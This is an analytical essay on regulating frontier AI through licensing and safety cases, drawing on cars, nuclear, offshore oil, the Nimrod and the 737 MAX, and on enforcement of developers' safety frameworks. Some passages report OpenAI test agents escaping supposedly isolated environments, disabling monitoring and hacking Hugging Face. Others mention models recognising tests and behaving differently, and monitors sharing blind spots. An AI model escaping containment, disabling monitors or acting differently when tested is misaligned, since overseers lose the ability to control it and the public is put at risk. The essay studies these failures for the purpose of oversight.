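Governments have gone much further with AI that drives. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, a manufacturer must document the hazards it has considered and how its design deals with them. A national authority, or a technical service working for it, audits this material and tests the car before anyone can sell it. The regulation first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and governments later raised the limit to 130 km/h. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a broader regulation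 for automated driving that requires an explicit safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs the Transport Secretary's authorisation. The Act requires the government to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government expects the full system to start in the second half of 2027. A manufacturer can argue about whether its car meets that standard but, unlike an AI developer that writes its own thresholds, it can't choose an easier one.

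In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test cars without a driver and another to deploy them commercially. Under its revised rules, the department asks applicants for a safety case. It can also suspend a permit. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

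The department had approved Cruise's cars for commercial use two years before the accident. Its approval did not prevent the harm, but because Cruise needed a permit to operate, the department could take the cars off the road at once without having to rely on a law written for another purpose.

Regulators can supervise cars this way partly because cars do their damage in small amounts. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents' worth of deaths per 100 million miles when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation studied the question in 2016. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe:

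3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

That is a lot of driving, but a large fleet can do it in a few years, and regulators can start with a few cars in one city and learn from minor collisions. A developer can't build up evidence about AI catastrophes in the same way, because the first one might kill thousands of people. The gradual approach would still work for more ordinary harms, such as small-scale fraud or bad medical advice.

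In England's health service, the law requires a safety case for clinical software, but no central body approves it. Under the DCB0129 standard, a company that makes clinical software must appoint a qualified clinician as its safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a clinical safety case. For an AI tool that writes up consultations, one hazard might be that it drops the word "no" from "no allergy to aspirin". The company works through its hazards much as Feakins and colleagues recommend for AI developers. The hospital or practice that installs the software must then write its own safety case under a companion standard.

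The hospital can refuse to install the software, so in theory every purchase includes a review. But a busy hospital may not ask for the safety case, or may have nobody who can judge it. In June 2025 NHS England warned that AI tools for recording consultations were in wide use even though some did not meet its standards. Nobody had enforced the duty to write a safety case before these tools reached patients.

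### The arguments about licensing frontier models

Supporters of licensing can argue that every other arrangement is weak. When METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, the model had been on sale for months, and METR had no power over it. If the same reviewers had worked for a licensing authority, Anthropic would have had to produce better evidence or delay the release. A licensing requirement would also apply to careless companies, which matters because Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it feared its competitors would carry on. Anthropic now asks for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

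Whether a licence is worth the delay depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. Suppose that one release in 200 would cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so that the expected cost of an average release is $5 billion. Suppose also that each day of delay costs the public $50 million in lost benefits. A 30-day review then costs $1.5 billion, and is worth it only if the reviewers would stop at least 30% of the dangerous releases:

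$1.5 billion / $5 billion = 30%

If the reviewers also wrongly held up one safe model in 20 for a year, that would add about $0.9 billion to the cost, and they would have to stop nearly half of the dangerous releases to justify the system. All these figures are guesses, and someone who thinks catastrophe is ten times less likely will conclude that no review could be worth its cost. Licensing could cost less if officials tested the model while the developer was still finishing it, because the review may then delay the release by only a few days.

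Probably no government could yet meet the required standard. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. That testing did not stop the release, and officials learned of Amazon's technique only afterwards. If those tests had been the basis for a licence, Anthropic would probably have received one. The flaw may have been minor, in which case a licence would have been right and the government was wrong to suspend the model. Otherwise, officials misjudged the model before its release.

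Critics of licensing also worry that large companies will shape the rules in their own favor. The biggest developers can withstand a 30-day wait and pay specialists to deal with officials. They also attended the White House meeting in August, while smaller companies complained that they could not see the rules. Another danger is that companies could misuse reports about their competitors. In the Fable affair, a report from Amazon, which is Anthropic's largest investor but also competes with it, led to the removal of Anthropic's best product. Amazon may have acted entirely responsibly, but a licensing authority would receive many such reports from competitors, some less honest, and would need to test each claim before acting on it.

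The most serious objection is that a government with the power to license could punish a developer it disliked or favour one that flattered it. Earlier in 2026 the administration had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Lawfare calls legally dubious. Officials in the same administration then withdrew the company's newest model through a secret letter that gave no details of the danger. It was natural to wonder whether safety was their only reason, though there is no proof of any other motive.

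This objection also applies to the present American system, because the Fable suspension happened without a licensing law. Officials already had the power to stop a model and no duty to say what standard they were applying. A good licensing law would limit officials as well as developers. It could require the authority to publish its criteria, decide within a fixed time, give reasons and face an appeal in court. It could also cover only models above a stated capability threshold, so that small companies would rarely need a licence. A government that wanted to abuse its power might ignore some of these limits, but Anthropic would have been in a much stronger position in June if it could have shown that Fable 5 met a published standard.

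## What happened where regulators have approved safety cases for decades?

British nuclear and offshore oil regulators already have the power that supporters of AI licensing want. A company must present a safety case to get their permission before it can run a reactor or an oil platform. Aviation authorities have similar powers, but the Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX went through every stage of approval and people still died from faults that the process should have caught.

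### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform run by the American company Occidental. On the night of 6 July 1988 workers started a pump, unaware that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Pipelines connected to neighbouring platforms then burst and fed the fire, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the month before without spotting the platform's serious weaknesses.

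Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* quotes him as wanting each operator to write a safety case through which it "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe. He also wanted operators to keep discussing their safety cases with a regulator other than the Department of Energy, which also had the job of getting oil out of the North Sea. The Health and Safety Executive took over as regulator, and regulations made in 1992 gave operators until November 1995 to get a safety case accepted or stop operating.

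By the deadline the Executive had accepted a case for every installation. Inspectors may have accepted the cases with little scrutiny, or operators may have improved their platforms until the inspectors were satisfied. An operator that could lose its whole income will usually fix a fault before the regulator formally refuses its case, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how much a regulator gets operators to change. The number of platforms that operators altered because of inspectors' questions would be more useful, but the Executive does not appear to publish it regularly.

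Australia has a similar system. NOPSEMA's *Annual Data Tables* (2026) record submissions of 138 new safety cases and 752 revisions between 2016 and 2025, so about 85% of submissions updated an existing case. The counts don't show how many submissions the regulator refused or sent back. Operators must revise a case at least every five years, and the Australian Government (2024) also requires a revision when any safeguard that the case identifies as critical is lost or removed. It also introduced a scheme for companies to discuss a design with the regulator early on.

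No accident on a British installation since 1988 has been nearly as deadly as Piper Alpha. This is weaker evidence for safety cases than it seems. Britain had one disaster on that scale in the roughly 23 years between its first offshore gas discovery in 1965 and Piper Alpha. If such disasters had continued at the same average rate, the chance of seeing none in the 33 years since the regulations took effect in 1993 would still be about 24%:

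e^(−33/23) ≈ 0.24

In 1989, before operators had to write safety cases, the government also ordered them to fit emergency valves to their pipelines. This old-fashioned design rule dealt directly with the burst pipelines that had destroyed Piper Alpha.

Injury figures could be more informative because injuries are more common than disasters. Offshore Engineer's *NOPSEMA Releases Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report* reports no deaths in 2025 and injury rates near five-year lows. But Australian unions disputed similarly good figures some years ago, claiming that bullying and threats had stopped workers from reporting accidents, according to Hunt's *Unions slam NOPSEMA safety report as unreliable*. A regulator that relies on companies to report incidents may be unable to tell whether its system works.

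Australia also had a serious accident with accepted safety cases in place. In August 2009 a well at the Montara oil field, off the north-west coast, blew out and leaked for ten weeks. Nobody died, but 69 workers had to evacuate. The safety regulator had accepted the drilling rig's safety case, but the Northern Territory government was responsible for checking the well, the most dangerous part of the operation, and an official inquiry found that it had done very little checking. Approval of a safety case protects people only from the hazards within its scope. Australia later gave the safety regulator responsibility for wells too.

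### Britain's assessment of reactor designs

British regulators began Generic Design Assessment in 2007 so that they could examine a reactor design before anyone started building it. The process now has three steps:

1. The company and the regulators agree the scope and timetable.
2. The regulators look for fundamental problems in the design and in the safety arguments.
3. They examine the supporting evidence in detail and decide whether to accept the design.

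A company with this acceptance still needs a site licence before it can build a plant, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can hold up construction at agreed points.

The Office publishes its standards in advance. It expects the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be below one in 100,000 a year at any site, and wants companies to aim for one in 10 million. The imaginary AI safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses the same one-in-10-million figure, but for 1,000 deaths. Reactor engineers can at least attempt to calculate such odds, because they have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail.

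The assessments have taken a long time:

| Design and main companies | Started | Accepted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR (EDF and Areva) | 2007 | December 2012 | Over 5 years |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 2007 | March 2017 | Nearly 10 years, including a long pause |
| ABWR (Hitachi-GE) | 2013 | December 2017 | Nearly 5 years |
| HPR1000 (CGN and EDF) | 2017 | February 2022 | About 5 years |

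The best-known change was to the EPR's computers. In 2009 the British regulators objected that the systems for running the reactor normally and for shutting it down in an emergency were too closely connected, so one fault might disable both. French and Finnish regulators had the same concern. EDF and Areva changed the design and added a backup for Britain that does not depend on computers.

An example with invented numbers shows why the connection mattered. Suppose the emergency system fails once in 10,000 times and a backup fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10 million times. If a tenth of the emergency system's failures also disable the backup, both fail about once in 100,000 times, a hundred times as often. AI developers that use one model to monitor another should worry about this too, because models with similar training may share blind spots.

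The regulators also withheld full acceptance from designs with unresolved issues. In December 2011 they gave the EPR and the AP1000 only interim acceptance, with 31 issues unresolved for the EPR and 51 for the AP1000. EDF and Areva resolved the EPR's issues within a year. Westinghouse had no British customer and paused its work, so the AP1000 didn't receive full acceptance until 2017.

The public's part is harder to judge, but the comment process probably did more to make the regulators explain themselves than to change the reactors. Anyone could read much of the design material on the companies' websites and comment on it. The companies had to reply, and the regulators could see both the comments and the replies. The Environment Agency, which assesses waste and pollution, also held formal consultations and explained how it had dealt with the responses. Specialists found the problem with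 the EPR's computers, and few outsiders could have done so.

EDF thinks British regulation has gone too far. In 2024 it said that adapting the EPR for Hinkley Point C, the first British plant to use it, had required 7,000 design changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Not all of those changes came from the design assessment, and EDF has a reason to blame someone else because the plant is years late and far over budget. Still, a regulator that companies cannot ignore can also force them to make improvements that aren't worth the cost. None of the four designs has yet produced electricity in Britain, so it is too early to say whether the assessments have prevented any accidents there.

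### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment of the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

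The Nimrod had a safety case that covered this compartment. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drafted the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence team completed the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

The draft contained basic errors, which the Military Aviation Authority now uses as a warning in its manual:

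| Claim in the safety case | Actual situation |
|---|---|
| The compartment had a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | Some parts had no insulation, and some of the rest was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

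The last claim was far from true. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. If the estimate covered leaks anywhere in the fleet, the RAF would have had to fly Nimrods for 26 million hours a year to have that many, which would take nearly 3,000 aircraft flying constantly.

The people who flew and repaired Nimrods at RAF Kinloss could have corrected several of these mistakes, but nobody involved them. In his 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said very few of them knew the safety case existed. It was fully accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE site.

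BAE also left much of the work unfinished. When it handed over its reports in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Haddon-Cave's executive summary. One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot-air pipe. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open.

Anyone who read the reports could have found this out. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed employee to the key meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The Ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, didn't read them carefully and also signed off, during a PowerPoint presentation. The team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that George Baber, who led the team, later told the inquest that mistakes were made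 in the hazard assessment.

The RAF had one more chance to notice the danger after the handover, when a hot-air pipe ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a warning, but the RAF kept flying the fleet with the same danger.

Drafting, review and approval of the Nimrod's safety case could each have reduced the risk that killed the crew, but none did. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and saved the aircraft. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. By the rule of three, 30 years without such a fire shows only that these fires happen less often than about once a decade. Even that is too generous, because BAE's predecessor fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment only in 1989.

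The Ministry was also under pressure to save money. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a target to cut the military logistics organisation's costs by 20% in about five years. Under such pressure, a team that expects to find nothing wrong will be tempted to spend less time looking.

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to a Military Aviation Authority presentation (2014). The government set up the Authority in April 2010 to regulate military flying. It rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", which he hoped would stop engineers from assuming from the start that a system is safe.

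After the reforms, the Authority's own audits still found that people often used safety cases as a store of evidence, without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He wants them to be short and written in-house, with a major role for those who operate and maintain the equipment.

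Lord Cullen had heard much the same advice years earlier, when he led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A senior railway inspector told him that having outside consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another former inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The Ministry of Defence had access to these warnings in a public report while the Nimrod safety case was still being drafted.

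### The Boeing 737 MAX

In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make a separate safety argument for the part they control. The Military Aviation Authority says this works because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions. Boeing's argument for the 737 MAX consisted largely of safety assessments, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve.

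The FAA allows manufacturers' own employees to approve work on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything. Early in the MAX project it let Boeing handle 28 of 87 certification plans. By November 2016 Boeing was handling 79 of 91.

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Each activation could originally move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests in 2016. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew, but Boeing did not give the agency's certification engineers documents explaining the change, so they had outdated information about how dangerous MCAS was.

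Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. A congressional committee later found that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test and did not report it to the agency.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, part of its flight-control software. The FAA's analysts estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots but let airlines keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, bringing the number of deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft only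 after the second crash, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

Under a law Congress passed at the end of 2020, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers, and must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates work on critical systems. Manufacturers must disclose information about systems that can take control from the pilot. Managers who pressure the authorised employees can face penalties. In 2024 an expert panel reported that Boeing had reorganised these employees' work in ways that made retaliation against them less likely but still possible.

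Peter Ladkin asked in 2014 why confirmation bias had not crippled civil aviation if company engineers were so prone to it. The MAX is the best reply. But commercial flying remained very safe, so one bad aircraft doesn't prove that delegation makes flying dangerous in general. The FAA's own engineers might also have missed the problem, though they would have had a better chance if Boeing had given them the final design.

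### Authority without evidence

The four questions about a stage's power give quite different answers for the four systems:

| | Before the decision? | Reviewers saw the evidence? | Could they stop it? | Cost of ignoring them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore platforms | For new platforms; older ones were already running | Yes, and inspectors can visit | Yes | The operator has to shut down |
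| British reactor designs | Yes | Yes, in great detail | Yes, with the later licence | No plant |
| Nimrod | No, more than 30 years after entry into service | They had the reports but did not read them properly | The Ministry could | None before the accident |
| 737 MAX | Yes | Not all of it | Yes | Little before the crashes |

The Ministry of Defence and the FAA both had full authority to refuse approval, but they lacked accurate information about the aircraft. The Ministry could have got it by reading its contractor's reports, while the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it about the change. In the earlier calculation, less expert reviewers with strong authority corrected more faults than experts with little authority. But more authority would not have helped QinetiQ, which had almost no chance of finding the faults in the reports because it read none of them.

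### Research on whether safety cases work

These are only examples, and someone who already likes or dislikes safety cases could choose others to support their view. The systematic evidence is poor. The main study, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), found that practitioners mostly think well of safety cases. But Habli and colleagues point out that its results come entirely from published literature and interviews, and that the literature includes very little systematic measurement. People who have spent years writing safety cases may believe in them because they work, or because they don't want to think that they don't.

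Rinehart and colleagues identified seven claims that advocates make, including that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods and make it clearer who is responsible for what. Another claim, that safety cases are "successful where suitable", is almost impossible to disprove, because an advocate can always say that a failed case was used where it was unsuitable.

In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied teams writing safety cases in Britain's health service, using 143 interviews and 13 safety cases. Writing the cases helped staff find hazards, including hidden ones, but it took scarce skills and time. Staff often could not fix the hazards they found, and some were beyond the control of even the people who ran the hospitals. The study supports the idea that drafting reveals problems, but it did not measure whether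 fewer patients came to harm.

Habli and colleagues explain that better studies are rare because companies seldom publish their safety cases or share data, research funding is scarce, and no manager wants to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare two methods. They also think the usual question is too simple. A safety case always costs money that could have gone to something else, so it is more useful to compare it with other ways of spending that money, such as following strict and detailed design rules. They recommend testing competing explanations of how safety cases affect engineers. Writing one might help engineers understand their system better, or it might mainly make them feel confident.

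AI researchers could test safety cases more cheaply than aircraft makers can, because they can copy a model. They could plant the same hidden fault in several copies and give each to a separate team. Half of the teams would write a safety case, and the others would spend the same number of hours on ordinary testing. If the teams writing safety cases found the fault more often, that would be evidence for safety cases. If they only became more confident, that would support Nancy Leveson's objection. This experiment would be much more informative than asking people whether they like safety cases, though it would not show whether safety cases prevent catastrophes.

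### What AI developers and regulators can use

Some of these lessons apply to any technology. Reviewers should have to state what they have read before they sign. A safety case should give the number of unresolved hazards or defeaters on its first page, so that even an inattentive audience would notice if 40% of them were open. The people who work with the system every day should get a chance to correct the draft. In an AI company, these might be the engineers who run its monitoring tools and the staff who handle reports of misuse.

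The MAX suggests that an approval should name the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and should lapse if the developer makes certain kinds of change. OpenAI has defended short testing periods partly by pointing to tests on "near final" versions of its models, but MCAS was also nearly final when Boeing made it four times as strong. Developers change their models all the time, so a regulator would have to decide which changes matter. It might get that wrong, but the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide.

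The Nimrod also shows the danger of relying on a good safety record. METR accepted some of Anthropic's conclusions partly because customers had used the model for weeks or months without disaster. The Ministry of Defence had 30 years of such evidence that the aircraft was safe, and was wrong. A safety record is most informative about the conditions in which it was built up, and a developer that gives an old model new tools changes those conditions, much as air-to-air refuelling did for the Nimrod.

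A nuclear regulator's timetable will not work for AI models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 four months later. At that rate it would release 15 models during one five-year reactor assessment. Developers could release models less often, and the pauses of 2026 show that companies can survive a delay. But an assessment a tenth as long would still take six months for each model, and few developers would accept that voluntarily.

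The science is a deeper problem. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail because thousands of similar valves have failed before, and a valve works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. Nobody has comparable data on how an AI model might cause a catastrophe, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently. Attackers also search for weak points. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally treated safety and security as separate fields, with separate kinds of argument, whereas a safety case for a frontier model has to deal with accidents and attackers together.

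Regulators could save time if they didn't review the unchanged parts of a safety case again with each revision. In Australia most submissions are revisions, and an AI developer's security, monitoring and incident reporting might change more slowly than its models. The regulator could examine these thoroughly every year or two, then spend a few weeks on each model's new abilities. Safety engineers have developed modular safety cases for systems that change often, though Habli and colleagues say it is unclear how widely companies will adopt them.

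Feakins and colleagues object to dividing AI safety cases into modules, because decisions at one point in development affect the rest. The concern is reasonable, since a monitoring system that was good enough for last year's model may miss what a more capable one does, even if each module looks sound on its own. For each new model, the regulator would need to ask for a new, separate argument that the old safeguards still work.

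## How can developers be held to the safety plans they write?

No regulator approves an American AI developer's safety plan, whereas a nuclear regulator can shut down a plant whose operator departs from its safety case. Anyone who wants to hold an AI developer to its plan usually has to wait until something goes wrong. They then have to show that the developer said something false, broke a promise, or endangered people because its plan was too weak, even though it told the truth and kept its promises.

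A false statement can be an honest mistake. Anthropic told METR that it had put negligible pressure on its models' chain of thought, then investigated and found that this might not be true. A heavy fine for that error would have discouraged Anthropic from investigating. Broken promises are often easier to prove than lies. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Penalties for lying or breaking promises don't make a developer strengthen a weak plan.

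| Failure | What an enforcer has to show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | What the developer knew when it made the statement | Access to internal records, protection for whistleblowers |
| Broken promise | What the promise meant, and what the developer did | Precise, dated commitments and compliance reviews |
| Inadequate plan | What a careful developer would have done | Standards set by someone else, approval before release, liability for harm |

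### Penalties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably cover Anthropic's mistake.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
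| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | No known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State Attorney General | Not in force until January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | No known fine; powers began in August 2026 |

The American penalties are small. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Suppose that keeping a promise would delay a release by a week, at a cost to the company of $5 million a day. Breaking the promise saves $35 million and costs at most $1 million, even if the state is certain to find out. Under the EU's rule, a company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million, so it would gain by breaking the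 promise only if the chance of a full fine were below about 6%:

$35 million / $600 million ≈ 5.8%

New York's legislature passed penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, but the governor's amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million. A company may care more about its reputation and the risk of a court order than about any of these American fines.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

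The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "High" cyber capability as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required for such a model.

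OpenAI answered, as Fortune reported that month, that the framework required these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning that it could work independently for long periods. Write C for High cyber capability, A for long-range autonomy and S for the extra safeguards. The two sides read the promise differently:

The Midas Project: C → S
OpenAI: (C and A) → S

OpenAI said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy. If that is correct, the release broke the promise as the Midas Project read it, but not as OpenAI did. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, so even under its own reading, whether it had kept the promise depended on a judgement that outsiders could not easily check.

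California's Attorney General has not announced any action over the complaint. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning all along, but it explained this only after someone accused it of breaking the law. Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework, and a ruling on this dispute would have helped settle that.

### California's suit against OpenAI

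After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of three kinds of failure. It alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, although it had ignored or missed signs that agents were already escaping. It says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also argues that the testing itself was dangerous, because OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models it knew to be unpredictable and ran them in an environment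 they could break out of.

Both of California's claims against OpenAI rest on laws much older than SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the first uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second alleges that the testing is a public nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. The nuisance claim matters most when a safety plan is weak, because a court could find against OpenAI even if the company had never made a promise.

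The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

But courts can count violations in other ways. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted each communication as a violation, and Johnson & Johnson owed about $302 million at $1,250 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such a court order would make parts of a voluntary safety plan legally binding.

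OpenAI denies the complaint's allegation that it stonewalled the investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026), the company says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident as severe. Its spokesman also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The objection has some merit, because Bonta and other attorneys general had written to Congress about incidents at several laboratories. But other companies' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI's statements about its own tests were true.

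A better objection is that California's suit against OpenAI could punish companies for candour. Bonta cites OpenAI's reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI also supplied the figure of 80. A rival that investigated and published less would have given the state less evidence. The state could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incidents, and by asking for higher penalties when a company hides one.

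No court has ruled on the claims, and nuisance cases can take a long time. Local governments in California sued paint manufacturers in 2000 for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous. They won, but the case did not end until 2019, when it settled for $305 million. The OpenAI suit may be useful sooner if it forces the company to hand over internal records. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened, though a settlement before trial might keep much of it private.

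Bonta's office may also be able to enforce a more specific promise. It cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 after the company signed a binding agreement requiring an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising Politico. OpenAI can't change that agreement alone, as it can its own framework.

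### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), a coalition of states complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated. The company could have checked this before the tests began. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

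A state's financial interest in AI companies could also weaken its enforcement. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued OpenAI, but a future Attorney General might be less willing to risk that money.

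The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating the whole industry, according to Detrow and Myrow. Such investigations can take years, and the Commission has announced no findings.

The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can get the company to accept an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the Commission accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. If an AI developer were under an order to follow its safety framework, breaking that order could therefore lead to far larger penalties than SB 53's fines. But the Commission would probably get such an order only after the developer had misled people.

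### Compliance reviews

A safety plan can be enforced only if someone checks whether the developer is following it. In 2025 Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed third-party compliance reviews, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. This is a narrower job than reviewing a safety case, because the reviewer checks only whether the developer ran the promised tests and acted on the results, not whether the tests are good enough.

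A team combining an accounting firm with a specialist such as METR may be best, because the firm would know how to check records and interview staff and the specialist would understand the tests. The team would check the framework's commitments one by one. If the developer promised to retest a model after every large gain in ability, for example, the team would look for each gain, find the matching test report and check the dates. It might also read the minutes of the meeting where the release was approved.

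Homewood and colleagues count security risks, cost and damage to the developer's reputation among the drawbacks. There is no established market price for such a review, but we can make a rough estimate. Six people working for four months, like Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, at an invented rate of $25,000 each per month, would cost

6 × 4 × $25,000 = $600,000

That is less than one maximum fine under SB 53. It is trivial for the largest developers but would be a noticeable expense for a small company. The time engineers spend answering questions could cost more.

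A compliance review can give false comfort if readers mistake it for a review of safety. It may also waste scarce experts' time, because a developer with a vague framework will pass easily. Reviewers could address this by rating each commitment as "kept", "broken" or "too vague to check". In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer using these ratings could have flagged the ambiguous clause before the release.

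### What public scores can detect

Anyone can score a developer's safety framework without its permission. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies and published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so each company can see what it left out. Repeating the scoring would also show whether a company had weakened its promises. A company that matched its best competitor on every point would score 54%, compared with the median of 18%, which suggests that many gaps aren't due to a lack of technical knowledge.

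The main limitation of scoring developers' safety frameworks is that a company could triple its score by copying text and changing nothing else. Scorers who read only the framework can't tell whether a developer keeps its promises, sets sensible thresholds or hires competent auditors. Wider evidence can also change the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% on their frameworks alone, but AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

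The scorers may also have a stake in the results. SaferAI, which carried out the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company that came third. SaferAI disclosed this, and readers can check its reasoning, but an independent scorer would have been better placed to judge G42's framework.

### Do companies carry out what they promise?

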